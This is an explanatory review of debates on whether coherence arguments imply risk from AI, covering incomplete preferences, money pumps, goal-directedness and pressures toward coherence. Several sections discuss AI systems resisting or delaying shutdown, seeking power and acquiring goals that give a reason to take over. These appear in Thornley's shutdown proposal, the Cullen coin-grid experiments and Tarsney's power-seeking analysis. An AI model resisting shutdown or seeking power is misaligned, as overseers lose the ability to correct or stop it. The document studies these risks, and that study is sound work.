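Together, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no joint preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

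Suppose John and David are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, someone will offer them anchovy, and if they start with anchovy, someone will offer them pepperoni. With their vetoes in place, they always keep what they have. If they agreed in advance to give up both vetoes, they would still have a 50% chance of ending up with anchovy, but the other 50% would be pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected utility would rise from 1.5 to 2, and David's from 2 to 2.5.

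The same deal would be bad for David if they had an 80% chance of starting with anchovy, because he would usually lose his favourite of the three. They can solve this by randomising, so that John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with a probability of one quarter. The chance of anchovy then stays at 80%, and the remaining 20% changes from mushroom to pepperoni, so both of them gain.

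Wentworth and Lorell argue that some deal of this kind is available whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. The collector's two eggs and her album fit this pattern. Once no such deals remain, a utility function can represent the system's preferences. They conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

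The paper presents this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and it identifies several problems. The deal may fall through if John and David disagree about which offers are likely. Another problem is that they oddly think ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade.

Thornley's reply builds on that inconsistency. If an agent can foresee the possible trades, it can compare whole plans and adopt the one that accepts both swaps. It then gets the benefit of the deal and can keep its preferential gaps in other situations. If it can't foresee the trades, it won't notice what it is missing, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

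That leaves the case in which something else does the planning. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process might look ahead and shape the preferences of an agent that doesn't. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but adds that it depends on which trades are likely. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses the egg with probability p and the album otherwise. In half of cases, choosing the album would have led to an egg with a dollar. In the other half, choosing the egg would have led to an album with a dollar. The agent misses out with probability

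0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so making it always choose the egg or always choose the album doesn't help. If the first situation comes up 60% of the time, always choosing the album lowers the probability to 0.4. A training process could therefore have a reason to remove a particular gap, but this is much weaker than showing that any capable agent will remove all of its gaps.

### Whether the gaps survive repeated choice

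*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) proves that agents with preferential gaps can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains. Under Petersen's rule, which resembles Thornley's broader one, the agent considers only plans that no other available plan beats, and picks any of these that no plan beat at an earlier stage either. The result covers chance events as well as known trades. It doesn't require transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no circle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next.

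So avoiding exploitation does not require complete preferences. But an agent following such a rule might still end up behaving as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern. After swapping her egg for the album, the collector will reliably refuse to pay a dollar to swap back, just as if she preferred the album.

Petersen replies that her refusal only reflects the plan she happened to pick. Given the same offers on another day, she might keep the egg. Likewise, a mule that can't decide between hay and water may set off towards the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up even though it never preferred hay.

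Unexpected offers are harder to deal with. Suppose the collector chooses the album over the egg, expecting no further offers, and the dealer then offers to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. She must refuse to avoid ending up with something worse than she could have had, even though she has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Petersen shows that such refusals can narrow an agent's choices only so far. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then the number of options among which it still chooses arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes, however many unexpected offers arrive.

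This result doesn't cover chance events, and it doesn't apply to the collector. She would presumably prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. She can therefore compare that package with both the egg and the album, even though she can't compare the egg with the album, so her options don't sort into separate classes. Petersen's limit applies only when no improvement to one option, however large, would make it comparable with the other.

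Wentworth objected in a comment on Petersen's post that the agent seems to pick a plan at the start and then behave as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If the plan involves nobody pressing its shutdown button, the agent might stop people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that the rule does not make an agent safe to shut down without further conditions on how it chooses.

Wentworth's description is right for a single run, because one complete ranking can describe everything the agent does after it picks a plan. But no ranking fits the agent's choices over many runs. For example, the collector might choose the album over the egg with a dollar on Monday, and the plain egg over the album on Tuesday, though she would never choose the plain egg over the egg with a dollar.

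### Preferential gaps as a safety design

Thornley wants developers to create preferential gaps on purpose. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proposed training AI agents to have no preference between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life until someone shuts it down. He aims for agents that pursue goals competently and don't resist shutdown.

The reason for using a gap is the same as in the sweetening test. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life and a long one. If either life becomes slightly better, the agent will prefer it, and so may resist shutdown or try to get itself shut down. A preferential gap can survive such small improvements. Thornley imagines an agent that wants paperclips and, between two lives of the same length, prefers the one with more of them. Its gap between lives of different lengths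 has no limit, unlike the collector's, so no number of paperclips makes it prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

To cover uncertain choices, Thornley adds conditions that together imply the agent won't accept worse results from its work to change when shutdown happens. Suppose an agent's work will score 3 if it is shut down early, which has a 65% chance, and 9 if it is shut down late, which has a 35% chance. Its expected score is 5.1. By putting effort into delaying shutdown, it could change the chances to 25% early and 75% late, but its work would then score only 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The expected score would rise to 5.5, so an agent that maximised its expected score would make the effort, but Thornley's agent would not, because its work would score lower whether shutdown came early or late.

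The resulting agent is quite coherent. Almost any action leaves some chance of shutdown at each moment, so the agent rarely chooses between lives of different, known lengths. Thornley says that its preferences in deployment are complete. It acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. The design uses incomplete preferences over trajectories to produce a maximiser that doesn't try to stay switched on, so it doesn't require advanced AI to be incoherent.

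Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea on agents that collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button delays shutdown. They gave agents less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life. On new grids, these agents varied the length and collected 74% of the coin value available in the time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for conventionally trained agents. The team also used the method to fine-tune four open-weight language models on written choices. These models gave something up to influence shutdown in a smaller share of their answers than models given ordinary fine-tuning, with a difference of 5 to 20 percentage points. The effect is modest, and making written choices is very different from resisting shutdown in practice.

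*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) shows that the coin measure also leaves out coins an agent gives up by choosing a shorter game. Suppose a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough time to collect a second coin. A conventional agent presses the button and collects both coins. An agent with no preference about the game's length presses it only half the time, and otherwise collects only one coin. It still gets a perfect score, because the measure compares it only with the best it could have done in the time it chose. The longer game could contain any number of extra coins, so the loss has no upper limit.

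Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about human preferences has a reason to comply. But Thornley's proposal is meant for cases where training has failed to make an agent care about human preferences, and such an agent would lack this reason to comply.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) addresses gaps in human preferences. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, which people have to make even if they can't compare the answers. They may choose differently if asked again, and a system will mistake this for irrationality. In the paper's model, an AI system always defers to a fully rational human. It keeps deferring to a less rational one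 only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants.

To handle shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. An instruction to shut down takes absolute priority over the system's task, just as the booking system would accept no extra risk of stranding a passenger, however much money it could save.

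## Whether coherence implies goal-directed behaviour

Even if some advanced AI system is an expected utility maximiser despite these gaps, the case for AI risk still needs a step from maximising some utility function to pursuing goals in a way that threatens people. The booking system that seized an airline had a utility function about whether passengers got home, but the axioms don't require a utility function to be about anything like that.

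### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in 2018. Ronny Fernandez summarises the argument in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*:

1. Any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function.
2. Not all behaviour is goal-directed.
3. So a system's behaviour can maximise a utility function without being goal-directed.

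The test case is a robot that just lies on the ground and twitches. Nobody would ordinarily describe this as pursuing a goal, which is all the second premise needs. The first premise depends on a construction. Let h be the agent's history so far, meaning everything it has observed and done, and let a be its next action. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise,

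and add up the results over time. In a run of 100 steps, the robot's actual twitches score 100, and any other behaviour scores less. The robot is therefore a perfect maximiser of this function.

The sum needs a small change if the agent can affect how long the run lasts. Suppose someone will switch the robot off after step 10 unless it moves aside at step 9. Moving aside loses it one point but gains it 90 more steps, so a maximiser would do it. To prevent this, the function can give 0 for every step from the robot's first departure from its actual behaviour onwards, so that departing never increases the total.

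In a later exchange with Grace, Shah spelled out the argument he was criticising. It assumes that we will have superintelligent agents, and infers that they will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. From this it infers that they will be expected utility maximisers, and so will seek power and kill us all. The last step fails for the twitching robot, which satisfies the axioms but does not seek power.

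Shah is right that the chain of reasoning is invalid. But his construction is useless for prediction, because you have to know what the robot will do before you can write down its utility function. Fernandez compares it to explaining an event by saying "the lady down the street is a witch; she did it". Those who replied to Shah mostly try to identify the utility functions that can be used to predict something.

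### Prediction and program length

Fernandez accepts the argument but proposes another link between coherence and goals. On this view, a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser.

"Best" could mean easiest. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code by hand, but it is usually easier to ask what you would do if you were trying to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the world, work out the consequences of each possible movement, and select the one to which Shah's function gives a 1. It would be much longer and no more accurate, so by this measure the robot is not goal-directed. The choice of programming language changes the difference in length by at most a constant.

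If we know a system's goal better than its behaviour, we can often predict the behaviour by imagining what we would do in its place. Fernandez therefore expects most systems that fit the definition to show instrumental convergence, for example by seeking computing power and avoiding shutdown.

Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical expertise find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing some goal, but that gives them no reason to worry that it will take over the world. This is a good objection to the first version of the definition, which depends on what the observer knows. It is weaker against the second, since the shortest accurate program for a laptop probably wouldn't represent goals.

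One commenter noted that to apply the definition to a proposed AI design, we would have to work out how the design behaves, and by then we could ask directly whether it would deceive us. Fernandez expects that most systems more intelligent than us will be best modelled as utility maximisers, but leaves the argument for another essay. Shah says we can't get that conclusion from coherence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a similar idea into a numerical score. Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, that there is cheese on the right, and that the utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes right 80% of the time, its expected utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method finds the most random behaviour with that expected utility, which here is also going right 80% of the time, and scores how much better this predicts the mouse than a coin flip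 does:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0 on the measure, and one that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores ln 2, because consistently doing the worst thing counts as equally goal-directed.

The score depends on which utility function we test. If we use Shah's, which rewards the mouse for going wherever it goes, any mouse with a fixed habit gets the maximum score. Fernandez's second version avoids this by counting the length of the utility function as part of the program.

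### Whether simplicity is enough

Most of the behaviours Shah's construction covers are physically impossible. An agent that receives one of two signals at each step could have seen any of 2³⁰⁰ sequences after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. It can't store a separate, arbitrary response to each, so any real system must follow rules far shorter than a list of those responses.

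This doesn't exclude the twitching robot, which could be a motor and a random number generator. Nor does it help to require a simple utility function. Suppose that a twitch is worth 1 now, 1/3 at the next step, 1/9 at the one after, and so on. All the future twitches together are worth

1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2,

so the robot never gives up a twitch now to protect its ability to twitch later. If it can do only one thing at a time, it will twitch until someone turns it off. By contrast, a robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have a reason to stop people from turning it off, and Shah agrees that it would be dangerous.

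The assumption of simplicity therefore has to be combined with some claim about what the agent cares about. Shah accepts that the argument for utility maximisation works if we assume that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple, but he thinks this already assumes goal-directedness.

### States and histories

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to preferences held at a single time over mutually exclusive outcomes. To apply them to an agent's behaviour over months or years, we have to decide what counts as an outcome. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considers two answers in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019).

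Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The agent seems to have circular preferences if an outcome is a snapshot of the world at one moment. But if an outcome is the entire history of the world, the agent may just prefer histories in which it makes round trips. Under this second definition, any set of choices is coherent.

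The first reading gives coherence some content, but it excludes reasonable goals. An author might want at least one person to read their book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot can show whether this has happened, because the records might be lost or false. In another example, which Shah suggested to Ngo, a musician wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

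Even snapshots don't strictly show that the traveller is inconsistent. The traveller returns to San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip, so they are never in the same state twice. We normally ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them.

Ngo concluded that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly subjective. In a later note on the essay, he said he was less confident in the two definitions but still endorsed the overall argument. The examples show that coherence predicts little until we say which differences between outcomes matter to the agent, but they don't show that we can never say this about an AI system. If developers train a system to make money, for example, we have some reason to expect it to care more about its bank balance than about sunburn.

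### The toy coherence theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) shows what follows if an agent cares only about the final state of the world. At each time t, the world's state S[t] and the agent's action A[t] together determine the next state, S[t+1]. A policy specifies what the agent would do in every state at every time. Only the state at the final time T has any value, and v(s) is the value of ending in state s.

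If every final state has the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case, namely those whose choices contradict one another in a way that links all the final states.

Suppose an agent can travel for free between the three Californian cities, or stay where it is, and cares only about where it ends up. Its policy is to go around the circle every day, including the last. On the last day:

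- From San Francisco, it would choose San Jose over Berkeley.
- From San Jose, it would choose Berkeley over San Francisco.
- From Berkeley, it would choose San Francisco over San Jose.

If these choices are all optimal, then

v(San Jose) ≥ v(Berkeley) ≥ v(San Francisco) ≥ v(San Jose),

so all three cities have the same value. No preference about the final city can justify the policy. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is an agent that could go anywhere but always stays where it is. Its choices would make every state at least as good as every other.

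The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the highest final value the agent can reach from state s at time t.

1. An optimal policy always moves to whichever available state has the highest V.
2. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses x when it could have had y, and sometimes chooses y when it could have had x, at the same time step. Then x and y must have the same V.
3. The policy leads from x to one final state and from y to another. If it is optimal, those two final states must also have the same value.
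4. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, they all have the same value.

If the chains leave at least two separate groups of final states, we can rank the groups to fit the agent's choices and use the ranks as values. The policy is then optimal for values that are not all the same.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem answers the claim that coherence is always empty. It rules out Shah's utility function, which rewards each twitch as it happens. They stress that the theorem would fail if earlier steps could carry their own rewards, and they conclude that coherence has content when an agent acts now to influence something far in the future. They also sketch an extension to nearly optimal policies, in which contradictory choices imply that two final states have nearly the same value.

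The theorem's test is easy to pass, however. An agent could circle the cities for years and still pass, as long as on the last day it would head for the same city from wherever it was. An observer who watched only one run could never show that the agent was inconsistent, because the test depends on what it would have done elsewhere.

The model has no uncertainty, so the theorem gives a ranking of final states, without probabilities or expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell call this the most important sense in which the model is a toy. The proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

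The theorem also assumes that the agent cares about the final state. Wentworth and Lorell say that people who object that any behaviour maximises something usually don't know what coherence means. They exempt Shah, who told them that he knew the objection was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different point, that coherence arguments don't imply risk until we add an assumption about the world or the utility function. One such assumption is that there is some resource the agent doesn't value for its own sake. If the traveller doesn't value money for its own sake and could have stayed in San Francisco, then the round trip wasted $150 unless the traveller got something else out of it.

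### Goals drawn at random

Even if we assume that an agent cares about final outcomes, we still don't know which outcomes it wants. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with such a utility function is more likely than not to pursue it.

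In the simplest case, the agent can accept outcome A now or move on to a choice between B and C. Each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so it moves on with probability 2/3. Without knowing anything about its goals, we can predict that it will probably keep its options open.

This prediction no longer holds if the outcomes are whole histories of twitching. Suppose a robot decides twice whether to twitch, and its utility function ranks the four possible histories at random. Either first move leaves two histories available, so each move is the better one with probability 1/2. An expected utility maximiser with random preferences over histories could therefore do anything, as Shah would predict.

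Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth, but may not be very useful for prediction. We often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing what it wants. If one door leads to a choice between A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, neither door is better for most goals. The claim is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would be useful for almost any goal.

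The calculation assumes that goals are random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Tarsney treats power-seeking as a default tendency that training might remove, and thinks it unclear whether removing it will be hard. The paper also assumes that the agent is an expected utility maximiser, although Tarsney doubts the argument that optimisation must produce one.

### Looking coherent and being coherent

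Grace instead objects that Shah's argument is about what coherence logically implies, whereas a forecast needs only probabilities. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, learning that a system is coherent could still make twitching much less likely and the pursuit of money much more likely.

This is correct, but it doesn't tell us which behaviours become more likely. For that, Grace relies on a second point: whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it really has, not on whether an observer can invent some that fit its behaviour. She imagines a system called Assistant-Bot that makes three deals on its user's behalf:

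1. It offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week.
2. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership, which adds morning classes.
3. It accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings.

The user now pays $6 for an evenings-only membership, when $5 would have bought one that also covered morning classes. An observer could still find a utility function that fits Assistant-Bot's behaviour, such as one that assigns high utility to agreeing to things, talking to the gym's sales bot, or prices whose prime factors have a large sum.

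But suppose it actually wants the user to have a membership, preferably a better one, and more money, and it weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is giving away money for nothing by its own standards, and it has a reason to change. A creature that twitches because its urges conflict also has a reason to change. Shah's function describes its movements perfectly but doesn't describe what it wants, so resolving the conflict would change how it behaves.

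Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

Grace also thinks that becoming more coherent will usually make an agent more goal-directed. For example, an agent that will pay anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a desire for some exact sequence of trades or for something unrelated. It will then want much the same things as before and waste less in getting them. Few agents that start out caring about things like money or clicks would end up twitching on the ground. Grace offers these as plausible guesses, and they seem reasonable for small inconsistencies like the price of a ball. It is harder to predict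 what an agent with deeply conflicting drives would come to want.

Ngo replied that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to have such internal preferences. Grace suggested that they might be whatever tends to produce certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which again defines them by behaviour. Ngo compared utility to the health points of characters in a game. People could prove theorems about health points, which have some connection to real health, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would be badly confused. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answered that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide which patients to treat first.

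Ngo's objection is serious for anyone who wants to measure how coherent an AI system is, because they must first decide what counts as a preference. It is less of a problem in the gym case, where observing a few more choices would narrow down the explanations. If Assistant-Bot could choose between the $5 membership and the $6 evening membership, and reliably took the cheaper one, a taste for high prices would no longer explain the original deals. A sufficiently strange preference over histories could still fit everything it did, but we would have little reason to think it had one.

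### What Shah and Grace agree on

Shah's 2021 reply to Grace showed that they disagreed less than their essays suggest. Grace distinguished two degrees of having goals. A system weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, so that its decisions maximise expected utility. She argued that coherence gives a system that weakly has goals a reason to become one that strongly has them.

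Shah said that this argument makes sense, though he doesn't know how strong the effect is. He objected to an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, which doesn't follow from mathematics. Grace doesn't claim that it does. She suspects that coherence has no effect on a system with no goals, and Shah agrees. He also approved her summary of the debate for AI Impacts.

On balance, Shah still thinks advanced AI will probably have goals, in the sense of caring about things, but that this depends on how people build it. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions from a store of specialist knowledge, would not care about anything. He thought it questionable at best to say that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything.

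## Whether incoherent systems are pushed toward coherence

A system with circular preferences could go on losing money forever. The avoidance premise of the coherence argument is that a sufficiently advanced system won't, because something will have removed the preferences that cause the losses. Money pumps and theorems can't do this by themselves. As Grace puts it, they are "not going to fly in from the platonic realm and reshape irrational creatures". She sees three main ways in which they could matter:

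1. The agent has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
2. The people or processes that create the agent have an incentive to make it more consistent.
3. Consistent agents have an advantage in competition with inconsistent ones.

Grace calls the combined effect a coherence force or coherence pressure.

### Systems that repair themselves

AI Impacts lists four rough conditions for self-reform. Assistant-Bot, which ended up paying $6 a week for a worse gym membership than it could have had for $5, would have to meet all of them:

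- It can detect the inconsistency. Each deal looked like an improvement on the one before, so it would have to compare the last deal with the first.
- It expects to lose enough to make the problem a priority. A dollar a week might not be worth the effort.
- The prospect of loss makes it want to be consistent. It could instead conclude that the dollar was well spent, since it paid for a series of improvements.
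- It is able to change its own preferences.

Some useful machines would never meet the first condition. Grace imagines one that tidies a house using only reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would not tend to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes happened to make it examine and change itself.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, expects self-repair to be more thorough than markets or natural selection, which act only on weaknesses that competitors are exploiting at the time. A system that studies its own design can look for every possible weakness, though Omohundro adds that it will remove them only if this doesn't take too many resources. Bales is unsure that advanced systems will modify themselves, and thinks the work that goes into building them is a better reason to expect consistency.

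### Designers and training

Developers can remove an inconsistency without having heard of a coherence theorem. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives the example of an AI system that spends $150 on taxis and ends up where it started. Its programmers will see the waste and try to fix it. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score, will also tend to remove the round trips.

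Losses from incoherence push a system toward coherence only if they occur in training or testing and lower its score, and if there is a better alternative that does not take too much computation. Bales therefore expects systems to come closest to maximising expected utility in situations that resemble their training. Arbital describes a possible exception, in which a training process is powerful enough to produce an advanced agent but certain to leave some particular inconsistency in place. The agent would then keep the inconsistency only if it also missed it when trying to improve itself.

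Developers also have reasons to change a system that is already coherent. Suppose a system values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days, which is odd but consistent. If its owner turns down a red ball at $13 and the system then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted $2. The owner therefore has a reason to make the system's preferences match their own, but this would make the system more coherent only if the owner is more coherent than it is.

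Training can even reward departures from maximising expected value. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems with absolute constraints, such as never taking more than a certain risk of killing someone, however much good it would do. If the reward penalises excessive risk whatever the benefits, breaking such a constraint lowers the system's reward, so training reinforces the constraint even though it makes the system pass up benefits. But this does not protect the system from competitors that lack the constraint.

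Ngo's *Value systematization* describes a different process, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader value. For example, a system that has separately learned to value accurate, quick and polite answers might come to see all three as ways of satisfying users. This can happen without anyone exploiting the system. Ngo considers it the most plausible way for advanced AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give it a reason to take over.

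### Competition

An inconsistent agent surrounded by inanimate matter loses out only when it stumbles into a trap. *Agency and Coherence* argues that the pressure to become coherent grows once coherent agents are present, because they will seek out inconsistent agents and take their resources. Most machine learning models train alone, so they face less of this pressure than they would among rivals. Grace suspects that competition could affect even systems without anything like preferences, by favouring those that are consistent about the resources they need to survive.

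Competition makes agents more consistent only if rivals can find and use their inconsistencies, and if the resulting losses matter compared with everything else that separates winners from losers. Bales points out that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
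| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Majority voting can give a board cyclic preferences even when each director's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob to choose Z over X. The board could then pay to switch from one option to another until it was back where it started. Democracies can have the same problem when one government replaces another. Yet boards and democracies have survived in highly competitive environments, which suggests to Bales that this kind of exploitability does them little harm or that voting has advantages that outweigh it. Another possibility is that boards are exploitable in theory but deal with the problem when it comes up, since a board that noticed it had paid to end up where it started would presumably stop.

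### What reform would produce

Grace expects a reformed system to have much the same aims as before but less conflict and waste, like the buyer of red balls who settles on a single price. A company that rotates between three chief executives might try to expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its core business the next. Even if none of them sabotages the others, the company will achieve less than it would under any one of them. Reform would then make a system more forceful in pursuing an aim it already had.

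These are guesses about a wide range of systems. Grace says the result depends on what kind of preferences a system has and how it detects and resolves conflicts. She also stresses that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent. Her example is the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that can lead someone to pay to move a switch and then pay again to move it back.

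In Arbital's version, each person answers only one question. One group chooses between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. Another group chooses between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, and most take the 9% chance. If 60% of each group made the popular choice and the groups were otherwise alike, at least 20% of people would make both popular choices if asked both questions.

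Someone who did make both choices would lose only 1.1 cents on average by switching. They would always pay the first penny, but they would pay the second only one time in ten, when they reached the choice that includes a guaranteed $1 million.

*Contra strong coherence* raises the wider question of why animals and humans are not strongly coherent if rich environments select for coherence. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the pressure is overwhelming. But the Allais pattern is weak evidence about how quickly AI systems would change, because hardly anyone has ever been offered such a switch, so there was little selection pressure to remove the pattern. Grace adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took biological and cultural evolution hundreds of thousands of years, and that how difficult reform is depends on the mechanisms available for it. Other forces may also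 have favoured apparent inconsistency in humans, because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

### Whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change

Grace doubts that a truly incoherent creature must, by its own standards, want to become coherent. The pizza customer has lost a penny and gained nothing, but was happy to make each swap along the way. It isn't obvious why they should trust the comparison between the first slice and the last more than the comparisons in between.

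The problem is worse if the inconsistency spreads to other preferences. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $2 in some trades, and between an apple and $1 in others. They would swap one apple for $2 and then swap the $2 for two apples, so one apple is as good to them as two. If they also value a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple to them and also worth two. By combining such trades, they could get from almost any amount of food and money to any other without making a swap they object to. If we take all their preferences at face value, they have no more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent.

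The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks a similar question about human values. Many people find these three claims intuitive:

- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
- Buying the suit is acceptable, even though the same money could save a child far away.
- The two cases do not differ in any way that matters morally.

The claims can't all be true. Someone who believes in objective moral truths will want to know which is false, but someone who doesn't might not care. One possible reason to care anyway is that people want their values to be consistent. Soares has said that he is built to care about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith finds this inadequate, because it makes consistency one preference to weigh against others, whereas ethicists treat it as a strict requirement. An AI system that merely preferred to be consistent might likewise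 stop resolving its inconsistencies once doing so interfered with something it cared about more.

Arbital's answer assumes that the taxi passenger, though inconsistent about locations, has a coherent preference for money. The round trip leaves them with less money and no better off in any other way. Even an agent that is a jumble of shifting drives might notice this and try something else. Grace makes a similar guess, since humans often notice that their desires conflict and try to resolve the conflict. This is plausible for agents with a consistent preference for something such as money, but it is a claim about psychology. It doesn't help with someone who is inconsistent about money itself, like the person with two prices for an apple.

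Bales gives another reason why an incoherent agent might resist becoming coherent. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. To make the successor consistent, it has to drop one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will be willing to pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse.

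Reform has a drawback, as the objection shows, but so does keeping the cycle. Suppose each swap costs $1. A successor that inherited the cycle would pay $3 for every lap, for as long as someone kept offering swaps. A successor that ranked A above B and B above C would pay at most $2 to get from C to A and would then stop. If the original system expects many such offers, it has a reason to accept the consistent successor even though it disagrees with one of the successor's preferences.

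### Repairs that leave the cycle in place

Wanting to be coherent doesn't guarantee success. In an example of Grace's, an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its other preferences imply that pears are better than oranges, so it compromises and sets the two equal, but its preferences are still circular.

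The compromise doesn't remove the cycle. Suppose the agent pays a cent to trade for any fruit it prefers and swaps for free when it is indifferent. Starting with a banana, it pays for an apple and then for a pear, then swaps the pear for an orange and the orange for a banana. The table compares the compromise with a more extensive repair.

| Comparison | Original preference | Oranges equal to pears | Pears above oranges |
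|---|---|---|---|
| Apples or bananas | Apples | Apples | Apples |
| Bananas or oranges | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Oranges or pears | Oranges | Indifferent | Pears |
| Pears or apples | Pears | Pears | Pears |
| Cost of one lap | 3 cents | 2 cents | No cycle |

Grace describes the agent as exactly as incoherent after the compromise as before. This is right in that there is still no utility function that fits its preferences, though each trip around the cycle now costs it one cent less. If it had gone further and ranked pears above oranges, its ranking would have been consistent, with pears first, apples second, and bananas and oranges tied for third.

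If the agent repeated the compromise, it would eventually become coherent, but it would no longer care which fruit it got. It could first set pears equal to apples, which leaves a cycle costing one cent a lap, and then set apples equal to bananas.

Grace suspects that failed repairs like this are less common than successful ones, but says she doesn't know. The view on Arbital is more optimistic, because a sufficiently advanced agent would presumably discover the coherence theorems and recognise the general pattern, as humans have. Such an agent could easily check the whole ranking of four fruits. An agent that has a huge number of options and fixes whichever conflict it notices first is less protected against bad repairs.

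### Money pumps that nobody runs

A system gains nothing by protecting itself against a swindle that will never happen. Bales points out that a swindler must know about an agent's inconsistent preferences, want to exploit them and have the means to do so. If the preferences concern a rare mineral, for example, the swindler needs a supply of it.

Coherence also doesn't protect an agent against most of the ways people exploit one another. Fraudsters can still deceive an agent with perfectly consistent preferences, better-informed investors can profit at its expense, and states can coerce it with military threats. Teaching a system about financial markets might save it more money than making it coherent would. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits, and rejects the avoidance premise.

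One reply is that an agent can lose out even if no one swindles it. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who wastes time and energy driving between them. Bales accepts that such losses can happen, but thinks this gives an agent reason to protect itself only against losses that are likely to arise naturally. Only an adversary would seek out every weakness. Bales also mentions that AI systems might be easier targets than humans if an adversary could get their source code.

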